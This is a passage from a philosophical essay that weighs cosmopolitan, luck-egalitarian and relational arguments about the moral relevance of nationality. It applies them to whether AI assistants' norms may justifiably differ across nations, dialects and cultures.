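Nussbaum allows people to care more about some people than others. Nobody has to give up local loyalties, and she accepts that these may be part of who a person is. She borrows an image from the Stoics, who pictured each person at the centre of a series of circles. The nearest circle contains the immediate family, followed by the wider family, neighbours, fellow townspeople and compatriots, and the outermost contains all of humanity. A world citizen's task is to draw the circles inwards, so that strangers become more like neighbours.

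Nussbaum allows people to give their own circle special care if they can justify it in terms that apply to everyone. Parents don't really believe that their own children matter more than other people's, she says, but they give their own far more love and attention. This is good because children generally do better when each has particular adults looking after them. Similarly, a country's schools may spend more time on its own history. In general, according to another of the Boston Review replies, cosmopolitans need a justification for treating a difference between people as significant, and it must be reasonable from a point of view that gives everyone's interests equal concern.

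Many localized assistants would pass this test. When Qatar pays for AI that works well in Arabic, it does for Arabic speakers roughly what parents do for their children, and other governments can do the same for their own languages. But this justification depends on everyone having somebody to look after them, and speakers of a language with no wealthy state behind it are in a similar position to orphans. On Nussbaum's reasoning, other people then have to do more for them, though she doesn't say who in the essay.

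### What Nussbaum changed her mind about

Fourteen years later, in *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) withdrew two claims that she said she had tentatively endorsed in her earlier writing on cosmopolitanism. One was that duties to all humanity should always take precedence over other duties. The other was that particular obligations, such as those to a family or a country, are really local ways of carrying out universal ones.

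Nussbaum gives a political reason and an ethical one. She had come to accept a form of Rawls's political liberalism, the view that a society's political principles should be acceptable to reasonable citizens with very different religions and philosophies. Many of these citizens think some attachments are worth having for their own sake, not only as a means of serving humanity. A political system based on strict cosmopolitanism would require them to deny this. Nussbaum adds that she would not base a world order on cosmopolitanism either.

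Nussbaum's ethical reason came from reading more of the Stoics, particularly Marcus Aurelius. She decided that removing particular attachments would leave most people's lives empty of meaning. She now thinks people should accept some strong duties to humanity as constraints, and then ask how far they are entitled to devote themselves to the people and places they love, though she doesn't expect a tidy answer.

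In the revision, Nussbaum also defends the nation. She argues that nation-states give people a voice in the laws that shape their lives, and that these states can't remain stable unless their citizens feel some attachment to them. But she limits this defence to liberal democracies, so a government that doesn't answer to its citizens could not use her argument to defend a chatbot that repeats the official line.

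Nussbaum kept the claim that people have equal standing, and the patriotism she defends must not exalt one nation above others. She gave up the demand that every local attachment have a universal justification. This makes more room for local norms in AI. A community might reasonably want an assistant to respect its mourning customs because they matter to its members, without having to show that they benefit humanity. Her political reason also counts against a uniform code based on a complete cosmopolitan ethics, if it applies to AI companies at all. She was writing about political principles, so holding a company's product to the same standard requires a further argument.

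### From equal respect to equal opportunity

So far the Kantian argument has said little about how much anyone should have. Nussbaum's 1994 essay touches on the question when she observes that the whole world very likely could not live as Americans do without ecological disaster, and that anyone who takes Kantian morality seriously should find this troubling. Darrel Moellendorf goes much further. His paper *Equality of Opportunity Globalized?* (2006) derives global equality of opportunity from equal respect for the autonomy of all persons, and he developed the argument in his book *Global Inequality Matters* (2009). The main steps, based on the account that Nath (2010), in *The Commitments of Cosmopolitanism*, gives of the book, are these:

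1. Respect for human dignity requires institutions to follow principles that the people living under them could reasonably accept.
2. This includes the principles for sharing out goods that people produce together and that nobody had a claim to beforehand.
3. Equal shares are the default for such goods, and any departure needs a reason, such as special need or efficiency.
4. Citizenship is not a good enough reason.
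5. The world economy produces goods of this kind under rules that people can change but individuals can't escape.
6. So those rules should not give people worse opportunities because of their citizenship.

The opportunities Moellendorf wants to equalize include income, education, health, housing and leisure time. In *Global Equality of Opportunity Defended*, Moellendorf (2009) reports that a baby born in Mali in 2001 had about a 13 percent chance of dying before the age of one, compared with less than 1 percent for a baby born in the United States. Americans born in the late 1970s completed more than 14 years of school on average, while Malians of the same age completed less than two.

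Moellendorf bases duties of justice on shared association as well as dignity. The review of *Global Inequality Matters* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his principle that these duties exist between people who owe each other equal respect and take part in the same strong, largely involuntary association. Caney, by contrast, does not make these duties depend on a shared association.

A Kantian might reasonably reject step 3. Frankfurt (1997), in *Equality and Respect*, argues that respecting someone means dealing with them only on the basis of facts about them that are relevant to the matter at hand. Equality is a different aim, which is to give each person the same as others. Isaiah Berlin thought that someone dividing a cake among ten people needs no reason to give each of them a tenth. Frankfurt replies that there is a reason, because the person with the cake knows nothing relevant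 about any of the ten, so it would be arbitrary to treat them differently. If he learned that one of them had not eaten all day, the reason for equal slices would disappear, but everyone's dignity would be unchanged.

Nath's objection is about the association. She imagines two separate societies that draw water from the same river and agree on rules for pollution and dams. It seems strange that they should now have to equalize everything else, including leisure. If Moellendorf thinks they should, the amount of contact between countries hardly matters, and his view is hard to distinguish from Caney's. If he thinks they need only correct inequalities connected with the river, he has to show how the world economy is connected with each inequality on his list. Nath thinks this is possible but would take a lot of evidence. The inference from equal dignity to equal shares is therefore much less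 secure than the one to equal standing.

### Equal standing and equal shares

Historical protests against discrimination suggest that people often care about equal standing. Nath (2011), in *Equal Standing in the Global Community*, points out that opponents of apartheid and the Indian caste system objected to the norms and institutions that marked them as inferior, not to the moral arbitrariness of being black or low-caste. They usually also had less than others, and Nath thinks large inequalities tend to undermine people's standing. But an assistant could give people grounds to complain about having less without giving them grounds to complain about being ranked lower, or the reverse.

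Suppose an assistant refuses to write degrading jokes about French people but writes them about Nigerians. A luck egalitarian first has to show that this leaves Nigerians worse off, which may be difficult if few of them ever see the jokes. A Kantian doesn't have to show this, because the rule itself treats Nigerians as people whom it is acceptable to degrade. Both would object if the assistant gave users of some nationalities weaker protection, for example by checking for signs of danger when a French user asked about an overdose but not when a Nigerian did. The luck egalitarian would object to the extra risk, and the Kantian to ranking people by nationality.

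The verdicts can also differ in the other direction when a language model is weak. If an assistant works badly in Makhuwa, the Mozambican language from the previous section, because there is too little text to train it on, then on the luck version its users are unfairly disadvantaged whatever the company's attitude. A Kantian would want to know why the problem persists. A company that has tried and failed to fix it has not ranked these users below others, but one that could easily fix it and regards them as not worth the trouble probably has. The dignity version gives no clear verdict on a company that neglects them because they can't pay, since Kant recognizes a duty to help others but leaves people some latitude in how they fulfil it.

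Kant's formula is most useful against slanted facts. A pupil who gets a history of her country with the massacres left out is in much the same position as the lender in Kant's example. She can't agree to the omission because she doesn't know about it, and whoever ordered it is using her to keep a government popular. If the assistant tells her that something is missing and why, it no longer deceives her in this way, although she may still have a complaint about the law that requires the omission. This objection holds whether or not pupils elsewhere get the same treatment, so it is really an objection to deception rather than to group-specific norms, and a single global code could be just as deceptive.

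### Advice about family duties

Equal dignity settles much less about contested moral advice. In the earlier case of the grown daughter who wants to leave home against her parents' wishes, an assistant would fail to respect her if it hid her legal rights or assumed that women from her country can't decide such things for themselves. An assistant that avoids both failures could still emphasize either what she owes her parents or what she owes herself. It can do either while treating her as someone capable of making up her own mind, so the formula of humanity doesn't determine which it should emphasize.

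Frankfurt's account of respect helps a little. Her situation and what she cares about are relevant, and her nationality is at best a clue to these. An assistant that inferred her values from her passport would risk treating her as someone she is not, so it would often do better to ask. But this only guides how the assistant finds out what matters to her, and doesn't determine what it should say if she asks what a good daughter would do.

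Nussbaum's cosmopolitanism does not favour giving everyone the answer that seems natural in California either. She argues for teaching children about other countries partly because people tend to mistake their own customs for neutral ones. Her example is the family. The two-parent household with a male breadwinner is far from universal, and in many places grandparents, villages or women's associations help raise children. She later drew up a list of human capabilities to give universal standards more content, and a later section covers that list.

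Kant's attempt to derive detailed duties from reason shows how easily local customs can be mistaken for universal duties. One of his examples in the *Groundwork* is a man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents. Kant says no rational being could want everyone to live like this, and he cites the South Sea Islanders, whom he had never visited, as people who do.

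## Whether an unchosen trait is for that reason irrelevant

The arguments from luck and from dignity both need more than the fact that nobody chooses a birthplace. But the most familiar form of the argument from arbitrariness goes directly from step 1 (people don't choose their nationality) to step 2 (nationality should not decide how others treat them). David Miller thinks this inference is invalid, and that the phrase "morally arbitrary" makes the mistake hard to notice.

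### Two meanings of "morally arbitrary"

In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, Miller distinguishes two meanings of "morally arbitrary". It can mean that a trait is unchosen, or that it is irrelevant to a given decision about how to treat someone. Nationality is unchosen for nearly everyone, but its irrelevance is the conclusion that cosmopolitans are trying to prove. Miller complains that they establish the first claim and then carry on as if they had established the second. He quotes Caney, who writes that people should not be penalized "because of the vagaries of happenstance".

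Miller gives the example of eye colour in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* (his reply to a critic, which a teaching website reprints under this confusing title). Whether someone has brown eyes or blue normally makes no difference to a job application, but it does if the job is to play a film character whom the script describes as blue-eyed. The applicant's eye colour is unchosen in both cases. A trait's relevance depends partly on what someone is deciding, so the fact that the trait is unchosen can't by itself show that it is irrelevant.

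To make the argument valid, a cosmopolitan has to add a principle that connects the two meanings. Miller suggests one, which gives this argument:

1. People are not responsible for their nationality.
2. If two people differ only in features for which they are not responsible, it is wrong to treat them differently.
3. So it is wrong to treat two people differently if they differ only in nationality.

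The conclusion now follows, but Miller thinks the bridging principle in the second line is implausible. People born with disabilities are not responsible for them, yet almost everyone thinks they should get extra resources because of them. The principle implies that it would be wrong to give a wheelchair to a child born unable to walk and not to her twin who can walk.

This refutes the bridging principle, but it doesn't show that nationality is relevant to anything. A child who can't walk needs something that other children don't, and it is far from obvious that having a Swiss passport is more like this than like having brown hair. Miller accepts that this leaves the question open. He thinks cosmopolitans need a substantive argument that nationality is irrelevant, and he argues that it is relevant because of the relationships between compatriots.

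### Holtug's defence

In *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back* (2011), the philosopher Nils Holtug criticizes Miller's objection to the cosmopolitan argument that departures from equality, including those nationalists favour, rest on arbitrary factors. He argues that the disability example is no problem for luck egalitarians, because they think disabled people should get extra resources precisely to stop them from being worse off through no fault of their own.

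Miller concedes this and relies on the film role example. He expects luck egalitarians to object if some actors become richer because they have blue eyes, but says this only shows that they already hold a principle about which features may affect people's fortunes. Calling a feature arbitrary, in the sense of irrelevant, states what that principle implies and, in his words, "has no independent justificatory force". For a convinced luck egalitarian, it follows that global inequalities due to birthplace are unjust, but Caney and others thought they had an argument for people who were not yet convinced.

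Holtug could reply that most people are committed to luck egalitarianism without realizing it, because they want equality within their own country and have no other good reason for it. Miller takes him to believe something like this, and disagrees. Someone can support equality between citizens because of how citizens are related to one another, as Rawls does on Tan's reading in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*. So Holtug is right about the disability example, but his defence still relies on luck egalitarianism, which is itself in dispute, to get from "unchosen" to "irrelevant".

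They also disagree about a rescue in which someone can save only one of two children. Holtug thinks it would be obscene to ask for their nationalities before deciding which one to help, but sees nothing wrong with helping the child whose poor health makes her need more urgent. This is a strong case against using nationality as a criterion. It also illustrates Miller's distinction well, since the children chose neither their nationality nor their health, but only health affects how much a child needs help.

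Miller replies that a rescuer may save his own child first, and that a Swede may save a fellow Swede first because compatriots are committed to each other and expect the same in return. Many people will accept the first claim but doubt the second. Even if Miller is right about both, only someone who shares the tie has this reason, so a Brazilian on the same beach would have no such reason to save the Swede first.

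### Knight's missing premise

Knight's *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* (2011) argues that Miller has refuted a principle that cosmopolitans never needed. The bridging principle prohibits different treatment, but luck egalitarians care about how well off people end up. Knight therefore proposes instead that it is wrong for two people to have unequal levels of advantage if they differ only in features for which they are not responsible. By "advantage" he means whatever egalitarians should be measuring, such as resources or welfare.

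The disability example now supports the cosmopolitan. Only one twin gets a wheelchair, to bring the twins' levels of advantage closer together, whereas treating them identically would leave one worse off. Even the film role poses little difficulty for this view, because a luck egalitarian can let the director cast a blue-eyed actor and object only if the actor's good fortune leaves him better off overall than equally hard-working people with brown eyes.

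Knight also gives an argument for his principle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is entitled to equal consideration.
2. Equal consideration rules out disadvantaging people because of their race or sex.
3. What makes such disadvantage incompatible with equal consideration is just that people are not responsible for their race or sex.
4. So nobody should be disadvantaged because of something for which they are not responsible.

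Miller accepts the first two premises. Knight recognizes that the third is the most controversial, and defends it by comparing features that seem to justify inequality with features that don't. People can fairly end up with less because they worked fewer hours, made less effort or made worse decisions, but not because of their race, sex, religion or class. The difference seems to be whether people are responsible for the feature.

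However, lack of responsibility does not seem to be the whole explanation of what is wrong with racial disadvantage. Suppose a cheap and harmless pill could change a person's skin colour, and an employer rejected black applicants because they could have taken it. The applicants would now have some responsibility for staying black, but the employer would still be wronging them. Religion is a real example of the same problem, since penalizing converts would be no better than penalizing people who grew up in the faith.

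Knight answers the case of religion by saying that a belief someone is responsible for should affect her share only through what it leads her to do, for example if it makes her work less or take more risks. He could similarly say that the black applicants did nothing to bring about their loss, because the employer imposed it on them. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a distinction between the losses people should bear for their choices and the losses others have no good reason to impose on them. To draw that distinction, Knight needs a view about which reasons are good, and knowing whether a trait was chosen doesn't provide one.

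Knight's principle closes the gap for anyone who accepts his third premise, but it leads to a different conclusion from the argument about AI. Step 2 is that unchosen traits should not decide how others treat people, whereas Knight's principle is that such traits should not leave people worse off. Preventing that often requires treating people differently, as in the earlier case of better support for Makhuwa. The principle therefore can't support step 4, that an assistant's norms should not vary by nation or culture.

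### Equality as the default

Cosmopolitans can also defend step 2 by shifting the burden of proof. Perhaps they don't have to show that nationality is irrelevant, because equality is the default and anyone who wants to depart from it has to explain why. This view is common among egalitarians, who treat deviations from equality as "prima facie suspect", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025). Gosepath's *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality* applies it to goods suitable for public distribution, of which everyone should get an equal share unless relevant differences between people justify something else.

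Gosepath's presumption gives people a default until someone finds a relevant difference, but it doesn't settle which differences are relevant, so Miller's question returns. Juha Räikkä, a philosopher at the University of Turku, argues that a presumption of equality applies only under a certain kind of ignorance, since people who have a substantive criterion of justice and enough information can already tell which cases are alike. The presumption is therefore of limited use to an AI assistant. If the assistant has no information about a user, treating them like everyone else is sensible. Once the user writes in Egyptian Arabic, the assistant has some information, and the presumption doesn't determine whether it should matter.

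Miller objects instead that a default is easy to override. Suppose two nations start out equal, and one chooses rapid economic growth while the other chooses to protect its environment. Before long, their citizens will have unequal opportunities. Within a country, an egalitarian could at least imagine confiscating all inheritances and giving each child the same grant at adulthood. An equivalent scheme wouldn't work between nations, because one generation doesn't replace another at a single moment. If an international body restored equality every thirty years, everyone who came of age in the meantime would still start out unequal. To keep opportunities equal all the time, a central authority would have to make every decision that significantly affects people's prospects, which would leave nations little self-determination.

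Miller grants that someone with a strong independent argument for global equality might accept this drawback. But he thinks that anyone who values self-determination at all has a reason to depart from a mere default. Luck egalitarians will answer that a child in the slower-growing country took no part in the decision and shouldn't be worse off because of it. That may be right, but it again relies on luck egalitarianism, and the default was supposed to be justified without it.

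Miller's objection is weaker against equality in AI norms, because such equality often does little to restrict national self-determination. Giving people in every country the same advice about chest pain would not stop any country from setting its own taxes or environmental policy. Self-determination is more relevant to what an assistant teaches about a country's history, since deciding on a curriculum is a normal part of self-government. Even then, Miller's argument, like Nussbaum's defence of the nation, is about democracies.

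The default view doesn't show that an unchosen trait is irrelevant. It does usefully require people who make distinctions to give reasons for them, though it doesn't require them to treat everyone the same. Bernard Williams thought this requirement follows from the moral equality of persons, which means that every difference in how people are treated needs a morally relevant reason.

### Doctors, lords and open borders

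Hillier-Smith (2025), in *The Egalitarian Case for Open Borders*, defends what he calls the principle of moral arbitrariness. It holds that, because all persons are moral equals, any inequality between them that arises from morally arbitrary factors is unjust unless something outweighs the injustice. The principle covers rights, freedoms, status and power as well as money. It therefore suits AI norms better than a principle about income, since what an assistant withholds is usually information.

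Hillier-Smith argues that two rival groups of egalitarians share the principle. Luck egalitarians use it to object to unequal shares. Relational egalitarians care more about whether people can live together as equals, without some having power over others or looking down on them. The hierarchies they most oppose, such as those of caste, race and sex, also rest on accidents of birth. If he is right, accepting the principle doesn't commit anyone to luck egalitarianism, and Miller's remark about preaching to the convinced is less forceful.

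Hillier-Smith illustrates the principle with two cases from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff. In one society, doctors on duty may park where others can't, and people have to clear the road when a doctor's car flashes its lights. In another, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. Only the doctors' privileges seem fine. He says this is because they help to save lives, while the lords have theirs only because of their birth.

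But most doctors chose to become doctors, so the two cases differ in choice as well as purpose. Suppose a society gives the flashing lights to people with a very rare blood type, who have to reach hospitals quickly to donate. They were born with their blood type, just as the lords were born with their titles, but the privilege seems as acceptable as the doctors'. Whether the privilege is acceptable depends on the reason for it.

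Hillier-Smith can agree, because his definition of "arbitrary" is not limited to unchosen traits. He says the crucial factors are those that are morally irrelevant, which we have no moral reason to take as significant. Defined this way, the principle is very plausible, since it requires little more than a good reason for inequalities between equals. But applying it to nationality requires first showing that nationality is morally irrelevant, which is what Miller asked for.

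Hillier-Smith tries to rebut people who defend national borders on the grounds that citizens have contributed to their country's institutions, have ties to one another and have an interest in governing themselves. He replies that people have these claims only because they were born in the country, so the claims are as arbitrary as where someone is born. Nobles could say the same about their estates and their fellow nobles, and this would not justify keeping the peasants out.

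The comparison with nobles is powerful, but the general reasoning is too broad. If an unchosen origin undermined every tie that grew out of it, it would undermine a child's claim to her parents' care. She doesn't choose her parents, and her claim usually begins with her birth, but few people think this weakens it. Hillier-Smith might say that every child has a claim of this sort on someone. But nearly everyone also has a country, and countries differ in what they can give their members, as parents do.

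A narrower version of Hillier-Smith's reply is more convincing. Citizens can't justify excluding immigrants by saying that immigrants haven't paid for the hospitals. That justification is circular, because exclusion prevents immigrants from paying. This objection has little to do with most AI norms, though, which don't decide who may join a country. He gives the argument a principle that many more people can accept, but the dispute is then over whether nationality is relevant to a particular decision.

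### Two rules for an assistant

An AI assistant might have a rule to answer users in the dialect they write in, so that a woman in Cairo who asks about a recipe in Egyptian Arabic gets her answer in Egyptian Arabic. Another assistant might have a rule to tell everyone except Nepali citizens what to do when a child has swallowed bleach. Both rules depend on traits that most people did not choose, but only the rule about Nepalis looks wrong.

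Under the bridging principle that Miller rejects, the dialect rule is as unacceptable as the medical rule, because it treats two users differently when they differ only in their mother tongue. Knight's principle does better because it excludes only the medical rule, which puts Nepali children in danger. The dialect rule leaves nobody worse off and probably helps people who read formal Arabic with difficulty. Miller would also reject the medical rule, because he thinks justice requires respect for everyone's basic human rights, whatever their nationality. So a luck egalitarian and a defender of national ties can agree about both rules while disagreeing about what birthplace means for justice.

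We can test how much choice matters here by varying it. Suppose the woman in Cairo had grown up in Finland and learned Egyptian Arabic at thirty because she liked the films. The assistant should still answer her in Egyptian Arabic. Suppose a Nepali father had been born in Britain and taken Nepali citizenship as an adult, knowing about the rule. Withholding the advice from him would still be wrong, and the harm would fall on his child. In both cases the trait is now chosen, but the right response is the same.

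Changing the reason has a much larger effect. Suppose the assistant recognizes a rural dialect and gives shorter, vaguer medical answers because its designers assume rural people won't understand the full ones. The rule still responds to dialect, but now it is insulting and possibly dangerous. By contrast, an assistant may rightly advise some people against a drug it recommends to others if they have an inherited condition that makes the drug harmful to them. They didn't choose the condition, but the different advice is for their own good.

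A bad rule can have a reason too. Suppose the company's lawyers worry that serving Nepali citizens will break some trade restriction, so it blocks all of them to be safe. That reason might satisfy shareholders, but it is a poor answer to a father whose child has swallowed bleach, since the company would be asking him to risk his child's life to spare it some legal trouble. This suggests that the reason for a rule has to be one the company could defend to the people it harms.

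### Step 2 restated

As a general principle, the original step 2 is false, as the disability example shows. A more defensible version is:

*Anyone who makes a rule that treats people differently because of an unchosen trait, or leaves some of them worse off because of it, owes each affected person a justification that gives their interests the same weight as anyone else's. Without such a justification, the rule is wrong.*

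The clause about leaving people worse off comes from Knight's point that identical treatment can also be unfair. The rest owes more to Williams and the idea of equal moral concern than to arguments about luck. The phrase "each affected person" matters because a rule can have large benefits overall and still be impossible to justify to the few people it leaves worse off. The justification has to exist, and it should be possible to state it honestly to the people concerned, but the assistant doesn't have to show it every time it uses a different dialect.

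Lack of choice still matters in this version, but less. Rule-makers can sometimes defend a burden by saying that people knew about it and could have avoided it. A library can say this to someone who returns a book late, but nobody can say it to a person about her country of birth. A rule that burdens her for it therefore needs some other defence, which it may still have. This also explains why the British-born father still has a complaint. He could have avoided the rule, but that isn't a good enough reason to endanger a child.

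One might object that the restated step is too weak, because a government can always offer some justification. A ministry that wants an assistant to leave out a massacre could tell its citizens that national harmony benefits them too. The demand rules out some of these answers, because the ministry would have to show that the omission serves the people denied the information, including relatives of the dead, and not just the officials whom the truth would embarrass. Kant's objection to deception also applies if the omission is hidden. But the demand doesn't settle every case. Reasonable people will disagree about whether an assistant should use more deferential language about parents in one country than in another, and both sides may be taking everyone's interests seriously.

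With step 2 restated, steps 1 to 3 now imply only that an assistant's norms should not vary by nation or culture without a justification of the right kind. The dialect rule easily meets this condition, as does giving people the emergency number for the place where they are. A rule that withholds an answer because local law forbids it is harder to defend, since the legal requirement explains why the company complied but doesn't establish that the law itself can be justified to the user.

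Miller could accept the restated step and keep his view of nationality. He already agrees that everyone's claims deserve equal consideration, and he would say that shared nationality justifies some differences in treatment. A cosmopolitan who rejects that justification has to argue about what shared nationality is worth, and can no longer dismiss it because nobody chose it.

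## Whether shared citizenship gives nationality moral weight

The main reason to think shared nationality has moral weight is that it brings people into relationships with each other. Sweden spends much of its tax revenue on people who are badly off by Swedish standards, though the same money would do far more good in Rwanda. *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State* (Klosko 2008) reports that in 2006 national income per head was about $43,500 in Sweden and $250 in Rwanda, where some 60 percent of people lived on less than a dollar a day. Few people conclude from this that Sweden should abolish its welfare state. If Sweden is right to keep it, Swedes have claims on each other that Rwandans don't have on them, and nationality, or something that usually goes with it, is relevant to at least one kind of decision.

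On a relational view, some duties of justice, such as equality, hold only among people who share a particular relationship, such as citizenship. Someone who holds this view can still believe that a Rwandan's life matters as much as a Swede's, but they have to say which relationship gives rise to the duties. Klosko sets two tests for any such account, and many accounts pass one but have difficulty with the other. The account must identify a real difference between people's relationships with compatriots and with foreigners, and it must explain why that difference leads to the duty.

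### Living under the same state

Thomas Nagel, who accepts that birthplace is arbitrary, denies that arbitrary inequalities are always unjust. His argument in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) runs roughly like this:

1. People have no real choice about belonging to a state, and it enforces its laws on them.
2. The state makes those laws in their name, and expects them to accept even the ones they dislike.
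3. An institution that treats people in this way has to justify any arbitrary inequalities it creates among them.
4. No institution above the state treats people in this way.
5. So the objection to arbitrary inequalities applies within states but not between them.

Nagel, as quoted by Klosko, calls citizens "putative joint authors" of the system that coerces them. They don't stand in this relation to foreigners. Nagel thinks everyone has humanitarian duties across borders, such as preventing starvation and murder, but he doesn't count these as duties of justice.

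It isn't obvious why it should matter in whose name a rule is imposed. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests that Nagel relies on an idea about responsibility. Thousands of people can each trade honestly and still leave some region poor, without any of them being responsible for the result. But a state makes decisions centrally and can carry them out, so it can be held responsible for the inequalities it permits. Miklosi rejects the conclusion. He holds that an inequality can be unjust even if nobody is responsible for it, and he argues that Nagel's reasoning, if it works at all, applies to the whole system of states.

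Michael Blake reaches a similar view from the value of personal autonomy in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (2001). He argues that inequality itself is a concern only among people subject to the same state's coercion. Coercion limits people's choices, so a state must give even its poorest subjects reasons they could not reasonably reject. Blake thinks this leads to something like Rawls's difference principle at home. Abroad, the concern is with people who have too little in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) illustrates the contrast with a Canadian whose life is thoroughly entangled with the American economy. She still can't vote in American elections, and she lives mainly under Canadian law.

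Critics doubt that coercion stops at the border. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel point out that a country can leave the World Trade Organization only by giving up its access to world markets, so membership is hardly voluntary. Arash Abizadeh adds that border guards coerce foreigners directly. A defender can answer that stopping someone at a frontier and governing most of her life are different kinds of coercion and may need different justifications. That seems reasonable, but it makes the difference between compatriots and foreigners one of degree.

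Klosko also thinks there is a gap in the argument from coercion to economic equality. The state's force protects people's lives and makes their freedom possible, so even the poorest citizen has a good reason to accept it. He says that in Blake's argument, distributive justice functions "almost as a bribe" to get her consent. Klosko suggests that coercion first justifies political rights, because people who have to obey rules should have a say in them. This version is more useful for AI norms, which more often raise the question of who may set the rules than of who gets how much money.

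Requiring the state to act in its subjects' name is also odd, because a government that ruled by force alone and claimed to speak for nobody would seem to escape the demands of justice altogether. Nagel avoids this by interpreting the condition broadly, so that even a colonial power meets it if it expects people to uphold its laws as participants. On that reading, autocracies meet it too. But meeting the condition only obliges a government to justify its treatment of its subjects to them, and doesn't entitle it to decide what they may find out.

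### Contributing to the same public goods

Andrea Sangiovanni bases duties of fairness between citizens on cooperation instead of coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks equality is a form of reciprocity among people who sustain the state's capacity to provide basic collective goods, mainly protection from attack and a stable system of property. Each of them relies on what the others contribute, so each owes the others a fair return. These duties would survive a disaster that destroyed the state's power to enforce its laws, as long as people kept paying their taxes and following the rules. It would be strange if they stopped owing each other fairness just because enforcement had ended.

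On Sangiovanni's account, duties of reciprocity can also exist between countries, but they extend only to the public goods the international system provides. He could therefore tolerate very large inequalities between Sweden and Rwanda, provided that each country treated its own contributors fairly and both got a fair return on what they produced together.

Reciprocity seems to leave out people who can't contribute, such as someone with a severe disability. They may have claims on other grounds, but then reciprocity isn't the whole of what citizens owe one another. More importantly here, contribution doesn't follow nationality very closely. A Filipino nurse in Oslo pays Norwegian taxes and obeys Norwegian laws, while a Norwegian citizen who has retired to Spain may do little of either. If contribution is what counts, the nurse has the stronger claim. Appealing to coercion leads to a similar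 result, since the Norwegian police have far more power over her than over the retiree.

Neither of these relationships is the same as nationality. Someone born in a country may have little part in them, and someone who moves there at thirty may have a large part. They give moral weight to living in a society and taking part in it, and nationality is only a rough indicator of who does that.

### Commitment among nationals

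Miller's account fits nationality best. He uses it to defend a Swede who rescues a fellow Swede first. He thinks compatriots are tied by their commitment to one another, and that shared customs only mark who belongs. As a caricature, he imagines that Swedes are distinguished by their love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture. He thinks nationality is more than a shared taste like this, which would be a bizarre reason to rescue one drowning stranger before another.

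Most compatriots never meet, and critics say that such a large group can't have the kind of relationship that creates duties. Miller admits that national identity requires some artifice. The cover of one of his books shows children in Alsace in 1918 being taught that their homeland is France, not Germany. He thinks the results can justify this artifice, especially the support that a shared identity gives to democracy and social justice, but only if the content of the identity is open to debate and revision and every section of the community has an adequate chance to contribute.

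The condition is essential because loyalty alone would justify too much. Members of an aristocracy can be devoted to each other and confident that their devotion is returned, but that doesn't entitle them to keep the best offices for themselves. And if a ministry announced what the nation believes and punished people who disagreed, the resulting identity would lack the justification Miller offers for ordinary national identities.

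A more recent defence, Maguire's *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality* (2024), argues that co-nationals have a relationship that is valuable in itself, and that this gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. Other considerations can outweigh this claim. Because it is a claim against people who interfere with the group, officials can't simply use it against members who disagree with them.

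### Ties that nobody chose

A cosmopolitan can reply, as Hillier-Smith does about borders, that all these ties are as arbitrary as the birthplace they come from. Nagel answers that membership matters because people in a society have to obey its laws and the state makes those laws in their name, however they became members.

Families make this answer plausible, as in the earlier case of a child's claim on her parents. A man whose sister falls seriously ill has a duty to help her that a stranger doesn't have, though he never chose her. But such duties have limits. He may spend his savings on his sister's treatment, but he may not steal medicine from the child next door or give his sister a job that he is supposed to award on merit. His duty to her adds to what he owes other people and doesn't cancel any of it. Similarly, Norwegians may well owe each other pensions that they don't owe to Kenyans,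 but this doesn't show that Norway came by its share of the world's wealth fairly.

Miller resists the idea that each person's need gives everyone else the same reason to help. He describes Ismail, a malnourished man in a refugee camp in Mogadishu, and asks how strong his own reason is to send money. It seems to depend on who caused Ismail's situation, whether others will help, and whether any of them have a special obligation to. That sounds right, but if nobody else will help, the fact that Ismail has compatriots gives Miller little reason not to send the money.

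If any of these accounts is even partly right, the general claim that nationality is morally irrelevant is false. It is much harder to reject the narrower claim that nationality has no weight merely as a fact about where someone comes from. On this view, nationality matters when it comes with an actual relationship, and only for decisions that relationship bears on.

### Self-determination

Miller's example of the two nations, one of which chose economic growth, raised the problem of inequalities that come from a people's own decisions. Chris Armstrong addressed this problem in *National self-determination, global equality, and moral arbitrariness* (2010), proposing that egalitarians treat some of the inequalities that follow nationality as arbitrary and accept others.

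Suppose the citizens of one country earn less than they could because they voted for long holidays, and the citizens of another earn less because their country has no coast. Both income gaps depend on nationality, but the missing coast is bad luck, while taking long holidays seems like something a people is entitled to choose. Anyone who distinguishes inequalities this way needs a criterion that also covers a child born after the vote, who had no say in it.

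In *Reading bedtime stories to compatriots*, Banai and Kollar (2019) look for a way shared citizenship could give nationality moral weight by considering a person's interests over her whole life. As a child, she has an interest in the society she is born into not ruining her prospects. As an adult citizen, she has an interest in governing that society with others. A nation could hardly decide anything that affected its wealth if only the child's interest counted, but if only the adult's did, one generation could take risks that ruined the next generation's prospects.

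To balance the two, they borrow an account of the family from the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. Parents who read to their children at bedtime give them an advantage over children whose parents don't. Stopping bedtime reading would damage something valuable in family life, so the advantage is acceptable. Sending a child to an expensive private school also gives her an advantage, but parents and children can be just as close without it, so parents' love for their children doesn't justify it.

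Banai and Kollar argue that peoples have something similar, "people relationship goods", which individuals can get only by belonging to a self-governing people. Taking part in collective decisions is a promising candidate. Inequalities within the permissible scope of self-determination can stay, but fair global equality of opportunity requires mitigating the rest. On this test, a country's choice of what history to teach looks much like a bedtime story. Keeping all the income from an oilfield looks more like the private school, since people can govern themselves without being rich.

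The analogy is limited because children usually grow up and leave, whereas a government goes on ruling adults, many of whom voted against it. Banai and Kollar don't assume that a people is free of conflict, and they leave for later work a full account of which goods are distinctive to peoples. Without that account, a government could describe nearly anything it wanted as essential to national life. Still, they value collective autonomy because of what it does for individuals, so a moral cosmopolitan can accept their criterion. The criterion also suggests asking whether citizens need a particular AI norm in order to govern themselves.

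### Three assistants

Whether these accounts support a group-specific norm depends on what an assistant is doing and for whom. The same model might calculate someone's housing benefit, help her son with homework and suggest a recipe.

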